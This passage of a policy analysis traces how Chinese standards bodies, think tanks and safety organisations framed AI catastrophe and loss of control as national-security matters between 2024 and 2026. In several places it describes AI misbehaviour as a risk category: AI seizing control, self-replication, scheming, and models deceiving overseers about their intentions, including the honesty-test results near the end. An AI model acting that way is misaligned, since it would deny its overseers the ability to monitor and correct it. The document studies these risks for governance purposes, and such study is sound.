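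Concordia also infers from the citations that international exchanges inform Chinese views even among people who do not take part in them. This is a fair reading of the Zhongguancun article, which could make a case about catastrophe to a security readership by quoting scientists directly, without deriving it from Party doctrine. Another state institution, CAICT, had already prominently cited Hinton's concern about AI "taking over" humanity in a July 2024 report on testing large models, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*.

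The citations are weaker evidence of how loss of control got into the framework. The Venice meeting took place in the same month as the framework's release, too late to have shaped the text, and commentators may cite a famous person whose work the drafters never read. But CESI, Zhongguancun Laboratory and Zhejiang University had all helped draft TC260's February document, so their commentaries may reflect what people close to the drafting were reading. Because of these ties, the four articles do not show that the framework had persuaded anyone outside TC260's circle.

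### The draft standards system

In January 2025 TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)", which mapped 24 current and future technical standards needed to implement the framework. According to Concordia, those on misuse for cyberattacks were already approved or in development. TC260 had only plans for new standards on loss of control, alignment, AI agents, risk assessment and safety guardrails. It proposed a guide to building guardrails as a response to loss of control, but Concordia could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

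The plan still went further than the February 2024 document, which had set no tests for long-term risks. Loss of control now had a place in the standards system, which meant that an official body intended to write something more specific about it.

Content standards came first. By October 2025, Sheehan and Singer report, some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in effect. The CAC already wanted labelling, and a regulator can easily check for a label, whereas scientists everywhere had few reliable tests for whether a model would resist human control. The order in which the standards appeared may therefore reflect technical difficulty as well as political priority.

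TC260 also gained a rival in December 2024, when the industry ministry set up its own technical committee for AI standards, with a working group on safety and governance. In March 2025 the committee published a draft guide to standards it planned to complete in two to three years, on subjects including interpretability, risk classification and agent safety. Both bodies had an institutional reason to claim new risks as their territory, regardless of what advocates told them.

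### Where the entries came from

The best-known essays presenting AI catastrophe as a national security problem date from December 2024 onwards, so they cannot have influenced the framework. Earlier TC260 documents narrow down when frontier risk entered its work. The general provisions of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), released on 11 October 2023, do not mention long-term risks, but those in the version of 29 February 2024 do. Xi's initiative, the warning by Hinton, Yao, Xue and others, and the British summit all came between the two versions. The February version also added a security assessment of the hardware and software supply chain, so TC260 introduced a traditional security concern alongside a scientific one.

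The wording gives a further clue to the sources.

| Element | TC260 document, February 2024 | Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-modification or self-improvement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception of people by AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power seeking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-awareness | No | No | Yes |
| Weapons | Biological and chemical | Weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles |

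TC260 revised its earlier clause for the framework, dropping deception and self-modification and adding power seeking, which the scientists in Beijing had named six months before. The framework's reference to self-awareness recalls the conscious machine in the 2021 article by Gao Wen and his co-authors. These ideas were also common in foreign research and easy to find in Chinese. Tsinghua University published a full translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The overlap suggests that the loss-of-control entry came from scientific work, but it does not show which text.

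Earlier security writing could have shaped other parts of the framework. The first principle contains the phrase "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a standard formula of Chinese diplomacy that Xi's Global Security Initiative also uses. "Dual-use items" is a term from export control, where governments have long grouped nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with missiles. TC260 had also published a white paper on AI safety standards in 2023. This earlier writing would explain an entry on weapons that invokes national security, but it is a poor explanation for a sentence about machines that become self-aware and seize power, especially since TC260 put that sentence under ethics.

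There is little evidence about the people involved. Tsinghua, where Yao and Xue work, helped draft the February document, but so did some thirty other organisations. Its individual drafters include a Jia Kai, and a scholar of that name has written with Xue on the governance of AI's ethical and security risks. If they are the same person, a colleague of a leading advocate worked on the text that first brought long-term risks into TC260's documents. No comparable link to the framework itself is on record.

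By September 2024, advocates who appealed to science and ethics had probably helped get loss of control onto an official list of risks, with a weak countermeasure and no duties for developers. The same list already treated weapons misuse as a national security matter. TC260 had not yet connected loss of control to national security, so advocates who later made the security case had the most to gain on that risk.

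## December 2024 to April 2025: the case for treating AI catastrophe as national security

Between December 2024 and March 2025, researchers at two Chinese think tanks and a university published articles that treated AI catastrophe as a security problem for the state. From February to April 2025, the government, the Politburo and the minister of state security issued four texts that classed AI in general as a security matter. Their dates and wording suggest that the articles probably did not cause the official texts. Both seem to build on the Third Plenum decision of July 2024.

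English readers know the three articles mainly through Concordia AI's newsletter, which picks out the passages on frontier risk from longer discussions. Its summaries are good evidence that an article discusses a particular danger or proposal, but weaker evidence that it omits one.

### Earlier uses of security language

Chinese writers had applied national security language to AI for years. Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argued that the central government was itself making AI a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. *A Reshaped World?*, written by scholars at Huaqiao University after the launch of ChatGPT, emphasises how leadership in AI affects a country's power to set standards, raise productivity and control information. That is an argument for developing AI quickly, and it does not depend on any danger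 of catastrophe.

More such writing followed in 2024, the tenth anniversary of the holistic national security concept. Yang Mingjie (2024) of CICIR, the think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), wrote about the concept's theoretical contribution from the perspective of AI governance. The article appeared in an anniversary feature in *World Economics and Politics*, whose editors wanted to promote national security studies as an academic discipline. Judging by its title, the article used AI to show the concept's value rather than invoking the concept to argue that AI's dangers are important, as an advocate of action on frontier risk would.

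*Systemic Risk Governance for Artificial Intelligence Development* borrowed a method from the doctrine. It argues that AI risks set one another off in chain reactions, and that regulators should treat each risk as a node in a network because they miss these connections when they handle each type separately. By August 2024 Yang Xiaoguang and Chen Kaihua had also written about AI's risks "from the Perspective of National Security", in an article that the blog post *To Serve Man* (2024) presented to English readers.

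Two Fudan University scholars came closest to the later argument that human extinction from AI is a national security threat. In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024) argue that AI would threaten human existence only if it matched or exceeded human abilities in general, and that obstacles to this remain. They attribute most present problems to systems whose goals deviate from what people intended, and they report the view that this could end in human extinction. Their first recommendation is to coordinate development and security, a standard Party formula. They therefore apply Party doctrine to the response to extinction risk, but their abstract does not classify extinction itself as a national security threat. Lu Chuanying did so in February 2025.

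### The CICIR essay

In December 2024 the head of the office of CICIR's Holistic View of National Security Research Center published an essay in the journal *Contemporary China and World*. The Party's Propaganda Department had approved the creation of the centre. In Concordia AI's summary, the essay contains these steps:

1. AI is the newest, most dynamic and most prominent field of national security.
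2. Its risks include attacks that trick a model, decisions that nobody can explain, deepfakes, AI-driven cyberattacks, disruption of society, and slower development than in other countries.
3. Scientific innovations can trigger catastrophes.
4. A policy of "development first, governance later" is untenable.
5. The Third Plenum decision covers AI safety, which will therefore be a "key area of work for the next five years".

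The author concludes that China should keep developing the technology and strengthen governance early. The author proposes preventing misuse in high-risk fields such as CBRN weapons, making AI easier to interpret, taking legal action against AI-driven cyberattacks and involving several kinds of organisation in oversight. The author also wants an AI governance institution under the United Nations, in line with Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

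The fifth step appeals to the Party's authority, which gives officials a reason to act whether or not they think catastrophe is likely. Five years is roughly the period the Central Committee allowed for carrying out its reforms. The fourth step uses Party language too, since the official study guide to the decision also warns against "development first, governance later". The author also repeats the formula "safe, reliable and controllable".

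The second step invites the same objection as the Party's pairing of development and security, which is that if falling behind is a security threat, China should hurry. To answer it, the author would have to show that catastrophe is worse or more likely than falling behind, and Concordia reports no such argument.

The essay also does not explicitly discuss loss of control, whereas TC260's governance framework, published three months earlier, had at least one sentence about an AI seizing control from humans. One plausible reason is that misuse fits the ordinary work of a security service, which can watch for terrorists with biological weapons and arrest them. Dealing with a model that escapes its developer's control takes engineering skills that an intelligence think tank may not have. The proposal on interpretability would help with both dangers, because engineers who understand a model's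 reasoning are more likely to notice that it is deceiving them.

### Lu Chuanying's essay and his talk at Alibaba

Lu Chuanying is an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai who had taken part in unofficial dialogues with American think tanks on cybersecurity and AI. In 2023, when he co-wrote a report on international rules for AI, he was deputy director of an institute at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank with local government backing. He was also an outside expert at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. On 5 February 2025 he published an essay on AI and national security in *People's Tribune*, a journal that the *People's Daily* manages.

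Lu traces AI's risks to national security to three sources: safety defects in the technology, misuse and irresponsible deployment, and society's inadequate ability to respond. According to *AI Safety in China #20*, this echoes the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by scientists from many countries. His examples include automated cyberattacks and making critical decisions, such as those in nuclear command and control, with AI systems that nobody can explain. He argues that governments must make existential risk and irreversible harm to society part of their national security agendas.

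The argument also needs a reason why a danger to all of humanity is a matter for any one country's security institutions. China's national security doctrine can provide one. In his 2014 speech, Xi called the people's security the "ultimate goal" of national security, and something that could kill everyone threatens China's people too. In Concordia's summary, Lu does not make this connection or quote any phrase from the doctrine, and his vocabulary there is closer to that of international AI safety research than to the Party's.

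Lu also asks for an institution to coordinate safety work between the government, industry and research organisations, and mentions the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model. It is unusual to cite China's national security as a reason to copy an American agency. By June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment was describing the institute as the rebranded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under an administration more interested in AI's opportunities than in its safety.

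On 3 April Lu gave a presentation to the technology company Alibaba. He said that AI safety was still a viable subject for cooperation between China and the United States, despite the growing emphasis on national security. He gave three reasons:

- Both countries share concerns about existential risk, which scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have voiced.
- Both governments want to keep advanced AI away from irresponsible actors.
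- Both countries gain if their technical standards are compatible.

He also wanted companies to join the diplomatic talks that foreign ministries normally conduct.

In the talk, Lu called existential risk "more critical" than national and military security, whereas in the essay he had wanted it on the national security agenda. The positions are compatible, since a danger can be larger than national security and still belong in security planning, but his emphasis changed with the audience. He presented extinction as a matter for the state to readers of a Party journal, and as a concern shared by the two countries to an audience interested in working across borders.

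### The CASTED article

On 31 March, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED), a think tank that the science ministry supervises directly, published an article on biosafety and biosecurity after the Covid-19 pandemic. One of them, Xu Ye, had helped to draft several of China's Five-Year Plans and its 2017 national AI development plan.

The researchers start from the growing threat of pandemics and count the misuse of AI in biotechnology among its human causes, along with genome editing and synthetic biology. *AI Safety in China #20* lists five ways in which they think AI could add to the danger:

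- Tools that predict and design proteins could help someone make a biological weapon or a new toxin.
- Models could work out how to make a pathogen spread more effectively.
- Generative AI could collect and analyse online information for an attack.
- AI could help to develop "smart microorganisms" that attack particular targets.
- Attackers could target the digital tools that companies use to design drugs and manufacture biological products.

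Only the last of these is a conventional cybersecurity problem.

The researchers want the government to list dual-use technologies, register the institutions and people who work with them, and provide specialised training. They also want China to lead the writing of international standards for AI in biology, for example to prevent AI-driven misuse of genetic synthesis, and to strengthen safeguards against terrorists. They cite other countries' investments as a further reason for China to spend more on biosecurity.

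This argument avoids much of the difficulty that Lu faced. Biosecurity was already a recognised part of national security, so the researchers only had to show that AI makes an existing danger worse, not that a new kind of danger belonged there. A register of laboratories is also a simpler demand than a new national institution. But the argument covers only one form of catastrophic misuse and gives no reason to worry about loss of control.

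| | CICIR essay | Lu's essay | CASTED article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal language | "Safe, reliable and controllable"; rejection of "development first, governance later" | A place on the national security agenda; no set phrase in Concordia's summary | Biosecurity, an established field of the doctrine; no set phrase in Concordia's summary |
| Catastrophic dangers | CBRN misuse; cyberattacks | Existential risk; automated cyberattacks; AI in nuclear command | Engineered pathogens, toxins and biological weapons |
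| Main request | Early governance, control of high-risk misuse, a UN institution | A coordinating institution for AI safety | A dual-use technology list and a register |
| Also under the same heading | Slower development than other countries; deepfakes; social disruption | Irresponsible deployment; society's weak means of response | Genome editing; attacks on drug-design tools; other countries' biosecurity spending |

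### Four official texts

On 25 February the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. It lists AI safety among the risks officials should monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on "constructing a safer China", Xi placed AI safety within the national security system. The session put AI under public security, alongside disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, and called for "preemptive prevention" of accidents in all these fields.

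Concordia AI thinks the two texts show a move towards more concrete measures, though it notes that detailed measures on frontier safety had yet to appear. Such measures would fit naturally in an emergency plan, because emergency officials already prepare for rare events with very large consequences. But as Concordia describes them, neither text defines an AI emergency, so the term could cover an escaped model, a power grid failure or a wave of deepfakes.

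The annual meeting of the legislature in March was less encouraging for advocates. The Government Work Report, which sets priorities for the year, mentioned large models and robots but not AI safety. The state planning agency's report referred for the first time to "integrating safety and ethics" into AI research and applications. The legislature's Standing Committee promised only more research on AI legislation. The omission from the Work Report is unsurprising because these documents deal mainly with the economy, but they show how little February's security texts had changed economic policy.

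Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay on national security in the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* on 15 April, the anniversary of Xi's 2014 speech. The essay covered terrorism, espionage and Taiwan, among other subjects. In a paragraph on technological change, AI was the only technology he named. He wrote that AI was developing explosively, that advanced countries were maliciously blocking others from catching up, and that new technologies could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way societies are governed. He concluded that China should improve its assessment and prevention of risks to keep technology "safe, reliable and controllable".

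Concordia thinks the formula suggests concern about loss of control. This inference is weak because "controllable" can also mean controlled by China, which fits Chen's complaint about foreign blockades at least as well. The paragraph is important because its author, the minister responsible for state security, called AI a source of risk in the Party's most authoritative journal. He wrote about AI again in 2026.

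On 25 April the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. The official readout calls for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", a passage that *AI Safety in China #20* regards as among the most specific on safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. Xi also wanted faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines.

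The passage still leaves out what officials should monitor, and the readout does not use the terms generative AI or artificial general intelligence. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public. Much of Xi's speech was about development. He wanted self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and he promised tax incentives, government procurement and other support. Four days later he visited a Shanghai start-up centre focused on large models.

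### Dates and wording

The CICIR essay appeared about two months before the emergency plan, and Lu's essay 20 days before it. Drafters could have added a phrase late, but they must have started revising the 2005 plan well before either essay came out. TC260 published its list of possible standards on loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks in January, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), so the February essay cannot explain that list either.

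The February texts list disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, the same fields that the Central Committee had grouped with AI in July 2024. The Politburo therefore probably took its list from that month's Third Plenum decision. The CICIR essay also cited that decision, which explains why it resembles the official texts without either having influenced the other.

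The language of the April session most closely matches that of emergency management. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are the usual sequence for floods and epidemics, and TC260's framework had already listed emergency response among its measures. The closest parallel in the three articles is Lu's complaint that society's means of response are inadequate, but it is too general to be a likely source.

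The advocates' more distinctive ideas do not appear in Concordia's accounts of the official texts. Those accounts do not mention existential risk, CBRN misuse, a register of dual-use laboratories or any promise of the coordinating institution that Lu wanted. In Paris, six days after his essay came out, Chinese organisations announced a national counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but they must have planned it before he published.

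Chen's essay is the best candidate for influence by the December essay, because it came out four months later and CICIR is affiliated with his ministry. Concern about competition with other countries and the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" appear in both essays. But these are the December essay's least distinctive ideas, and its specific point about CBRN weapons is missing from Concordia's account of Chen's essay. The similarity could equally mean that CICIR was expressing views the ministry already held.

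Advocates who used legal language in the same months did no better. On 29 March, scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released the third version of their model AI law. It kept a licensing system for high-risk applications and added protection for employees who report major harms or falsified security assessments. These demands are more enforceable than those in the three security articles, but the draft has no official status, and the legislature had just declined to make an AI law a priority. By the spring of 2025, neither kind of argument had led to a requirement that developers test for catastrophic risks.

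DeepSeek's success is a competing explanation for the April session. Concordia suggests that it may have increased the leadership's interest in AI, which would explain both the time Xi gave to development and the brief passage on safety. Earlier remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos also suggest that the leadership's concern did not depend on security writing. In January 2024, Premier Li Qiang called human control of AI a red line. A year later, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unrestrained AI competition a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected danger, and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence.

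### Whether the language was a deliberate choice

No Chinese advocate is known to have said that they adopted security language to win attention for frontier risk. Two academic articles from 2024 discuss how security agendas are made, but neither amounts to such a statement.

Li Yan (2024), of CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, uses the word "securitization" in her title in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Western scholars, among them Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the United States, use the word for a kind of persuasion. A reader who saw only Li's title might therefore mistake it for an admission that she is using persuasion as a strategy. Li first asks why AI affects national security at all, which she calls the "sense of security". She then uses "securitization" (*anquanhua*) for the practical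 work that follows, in which the state designs and controls a process for protecting national security and builds the capacity to do so.

Ding Di (2024), who like Lu works at Tongji University, gives advice closer to strategy. Ding argues that America's AI security agenda has weakened trust between countries and that China needs its own, with proposals that serve a wider public. He wants China to use security arguments to steer international governance while protecting its own interests. His advice on framing is meant for the state and concerns influence abroad, not how scientists can get Chinese officials to listen.

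Lu's change of emphasis between February and April is consistent with a deliberate choice, though people often adjust a talk to its audience without any long-term plan. Writers also had other reasons to use security language. An anniversary feature was a natural place for it, and a scholar of national security would use it anyway. Official speeches then gave writers more of it to draw on. After the April session, Zhang Xin opened a commentary on the *Global Times* website, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to Firmly Grasp the Initiative in AI Governance"), by quoting Xi on unprecedented risks. He then listed loss of control of the technology among the dangers that could threaten national security, and complained about Western technology blockades. Zhang took the phrase from Xi, and it gave him an approved way to mention loss of control.

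### Security as state control

Alex Colville of the China Media Project says that AI *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in China puts the Party's political security first. If he is right, advocates who call AI catastrophe a national security matter risk strengthening censorship and gaining little protection against catastrophe. The national standard for generative AI already lists "endangering national security" among violations of core socialist values. Sample test questions that a key body in the drafting process helped write treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible security risk.

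Colville adds that some people who work on AI safety count using AI to entrench authoritarian rule as a catastrophic risk. On that view, a security argument could reduce one such risk and increase another.

Sheehan replied, according to Colville, that the official meaning of *anquan* has begun to include international concerns about existential danger. The texts of these months partly support him. The CICIR author put CBRN misuse and deepfakes under one heading, and the Politburo grouped AI with industrial accidents and unsafe food, which have little to do with censorship. The concept can evidently cover both political control and protection from catastrophe.

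A broad concept of security does not settle which purpose gets money and staff when two compete. The contents page of the May 2025 white paper on national security, from China's State Council Information Office, gives some indication. Its chapter on what security work should protect begins with the Party's rule and the socialist system and ends with safe and reliable "emerging fields", after the people's welfare, economic development and territory. AI safety also competes with economic growth. The Carnegie Endowment judged in June 2025 that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety, but that their immediate priority was innovation to stimulate the economy.

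Company practice supports Colville's view more than Sheehan's. On 17 April, two weeks after Lu spoke at Alibaba about existential risk, the company and a state standards institute released a report on the safety of its models. *AI Safety in China #20* found the report unusually open about methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Most of the work was meant to comply with Chinese regulations, and the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. Alibaba had probably finished most of the report before Lu's visit, so it can't show whether he persuaded the company, but it does show what a leading developer thought the existing rules required.

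Security doctrine can still support more technical demands. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, submitted an article on 9 April that applies "bottom-line thinking", the Party's term for preparing for the worst case, to an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster. Weng (2025) objects that existing controls cover only processes and results, and neglect later effects and who or what creates the risk. He calls for transparent algorithms, safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. These rules would apply to an AI system's design as well as its output. But Weng also puts energy consumption and the erosion of society under the same heading, and a doctoral student's article carries far less weight than the national standard with its bank of test questions.

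## 2025: safety organisations and the appeal to international standing

Writers at CICIR and elsewhere presented AI catastrophe as a national security matter. A better-known group of advocates relied instead on scientific authority, tests of AI models and China's wish for a place in world AI governance. In 2025 members of this group launched a national counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes and published danger thresholds for developers. They made little use of security doctrine, so comparing their results with those of the security writers helps in judging the security argument.

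### How CnAISDA came about

The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews to reconstruct what followed in China. At a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in response to the US-based physicist Max Tegmark.

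Several groups then competed for the role of China's AI safety institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi, who had warned the UN Security Council about extinction in 2023, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he gave a talk at the United Nations with a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That is a literal translation of the Chinese name that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) later took.

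CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- three state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks close to government: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

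CCID was the surprising inclusion, because it works broadly on industrial development and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development interests against safety interests.

Xue Lan, whose Tsinghua institute co-hosted the event, introduced the association as a network of existing organisations that would represent China in international discussions of AI safety. Andrew Yao gave the keynote speech, on the growth of technical safety teams in China. Fu Ying, the former vice minister, became the association's public advocate, although its website does not mention her. At another event in Paris and in a newspaper article for English readers, she presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes.

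In her article calling for cooperation, Fu also defended the open-source models that many Chinese companies release. She was responding to Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that publishing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people to find problems.

### Government backing and capacity

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find the claim credible but could not establish which part of the government provided it. They think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Chinese state media covered the launch extensively, but no government representative had publicly endorsed the association when Concordia described it soon afterwards.

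In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, it had announced no director, and its website named ten experts without giving their roles. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* judged it unlikely to play the same role as the British and American institutes in the short term.

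Some CnAISDA members test models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026, with tests in June and July. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. China therefore has organisations that can test models without CnAISDA, which has no evident power to make a developer submit a model.

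### The founders as policy entrepreneurs

Singer and colleagues call Fu, Yao and Xue "policy entrepreneurs", a political science term for people who invest time, reputation and contacts in promoting a policy and look for a moment when decision-makers are ready to accept it. Policy entrepreneurs often lack the power to decide, and they succeed by attaching their proposal to something that the people in power already want.

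On this account, the founders had worried about catastrophic risks for years and had contacts both in government and among foreign scientists. The new safety institutes abroad gave them an opportunity, because China would be missing from important discussions if it had no institute of its own. A network also meant the government did not have to choose among the competing institutions, and it imposed no new rules on companies at a time when the leadership wanted growth.

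The account explains the timing and form of CnAISDA well. It is less clear how far the founders changed the government's mind about risk, since Singer and colleagues themselves think the backing came mainly from a wish to take part in global governance. But the founders probably influenced the association's purpose. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's launch document discussed catastrophic and existential risks. If the government had wanted only a role in global governance, it could have done as France and India did.

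Singer and colleagues also suggest that the group may have influenced Xi, and point to his remarks at the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025. In February the founders had called for early warning about AI systems that might bring catastrophe, and in April Xi similarly called for risk warning and emergency response. But his terms are standard in emergency management, and the passage does not include the more distinctive words "catastrophic" and "existential".

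They named the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of the association's influence at home. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. His appearance shows that the central government valued the event, but not that it had adopted the founders' concerns. CnAISDA used the conference to meet foreign counterparts. In October, Elmgren, Singer and Guest still saw obstacles to CnAISDA turning its ambition into influence (*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 2025).

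### Security language in the Chinese texts

The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Singer and colleagues think this may show that the founders stress safety to foreigners and development at home. If so, they might also have made national security arguments in Chinese.

The launch document gives little support to that suspicion. The phrase "national security" (*guojia anquan*) appears in neither the Chinese nor the English version. Most of the official language in the Chinese text comes from diplomacy, such as the slogan about extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits. The text also uses the three adjectives of the formula "safe, reliable and controllable", in a different order. The closest it comes to a security argument is a call for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and organised crime.

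The Chinese version also warns of catastrophic and existential risks, so the founders did not hide their larger fears from Chinese readers. It is slightly vaguer than the English, asking for early warning rather than early warning *thresholds*. However, the founders presented the document in Paris, and the association's website had no Chinese version in mid-2025, so the text is limited evidence of how they argue with officials in Beijing.

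CAICT writes for a domestic readership. In the foreword to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance"), CAICT (2026) argues that industry can achieve lasting, high-quality growth only if a "safety core" is embedded in the "flywheel" of development. It calls for a dynamic *anquanguan*, or outlook on safety. The Chinese name of the holistic national security concept ends with the same word, but CAICT leaves out "national" and addresses companies rather than security officials.

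Both vocabularies were sometimes used at the same event. At a Beijing seminar in July 2026, Zeng said that the United Nations was uniquely placed to be the central platform for AI safety. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global governance* also quotes an unnamed security expert at the seminar, who complained that the American company Anthropic had put tracking code in its programming tool to target China. Both speakers were discussing AI *anquan*, but the expert's complaint gave China a reason to distrust foreign developers, while Zeng was asking China to work with them.

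### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge, promising to set up safety teams and test their models rigorously. Concordia notes that the international commitments made in Seoul put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published their own thresholds in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose AI that is separate from TC260's governance framework.

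AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's website, divides the dangers into four domains.

| Domain | Source of the threat | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious outsiders | Someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm |
| Loss of control | The model's tendency to undermine control | Human oversight fades gradually, or AI systems actively resist it |
| Accident | Human error or a model's misjudgement | One failure in critical infrastructure sets off others |
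| Systemic | A poor fit between AI and institutions | Widespread use harms society even if no single model is dangerous |

The tests cover seven narrower areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion and manipulation, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by AI agents acting together. Loss of control therefore has its own tests, whereas TC260 gave it one sentence in 2024.

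Each risk has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model may be approaching one. Shanghai AI Lab's researchers had described the yellow line in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which takes its name from the idea that safety and capability should advance together. They presented the yellow line as an extension of foreign safety policies such as Anthropic's. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches the yellow line should strengthen protections and arrange additional oversight before proceeding. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or public release.

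In biology, for example, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A developer cannot safely test for that outcome directly, so it uses substitutes such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills needed for practical biological research.

A model that does badly on both stays below the yellow line. One that does well may have enough knowledge to help an attacker, so the developer should add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who can use it. The developer must then judge whether the model would make a harmful agent easier to obtain in practice. The developer cannot judge this from the scores alone, because a model can answer exam questions correctly and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

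The answer also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users and block dangerous requests. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and pass on the altered version, and the company cannot recall the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers of open models respond at a lower level of capability, so a biology score that is acceptable for a closed model could be too high for an open one.

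Tse and colleagues work at Concordia and Z.AI, the model developer also known as Zhipu. Their guide is a companion to the second version of the joint framework and keeps its red and yellow lines. They accept Fu's point that openness helps outsiders find flaws, but treat publication as irreversible. They leave loss of control off their own list of dangers that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence for including it.

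Shanghai AI Lab reported its first test results in July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It found that no model had crossed a red line and that none had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Elmgren and colleagues point out that the laboratory ran tests with software from Britain's AI safety institute. The laboratory also drew on Anthropic's policy. Together, these are unusually direct evidence that foreign technical work shaped a Chinese safety text.

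Security language is a minor part of this work. Tse and colleagues say the red lines cover areas that could threaten "public safety and national security", but they use the phrase in its ordinary sense, without invoking Party doctrine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Shanghai AI Lab's update of the test report, calls AI safety "a global public good". Xue led the drafting of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions on the same idea.

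### Concordia's monitoring of models

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, whose first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and compared models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On one test of safeguards, where higher scores mean stronger protection, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models scored above 80 on every safeguard test.

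Concordia uses honesty as one of its measures of loss-of-control risk. A dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions, which would make it harder for people to notice that they were losing control. On MASK, a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50. Honesty is an indirect measure, since a model can lie in a test without being able to escape human control.

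In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers can train a model to refuse recognisable requests, such as a question about making a toxin, but have no equally simple way to make it honest when it has a reason to deceive. Chinese regulation may widen the gap, because it already requires companies to test for forbidden answers, and they can extend those methods to questions about weapons more easily than to a model's intentions. But Concordia AI's monitoring covers developers worldwide, so Chinese rules cannot be the whole explanation.

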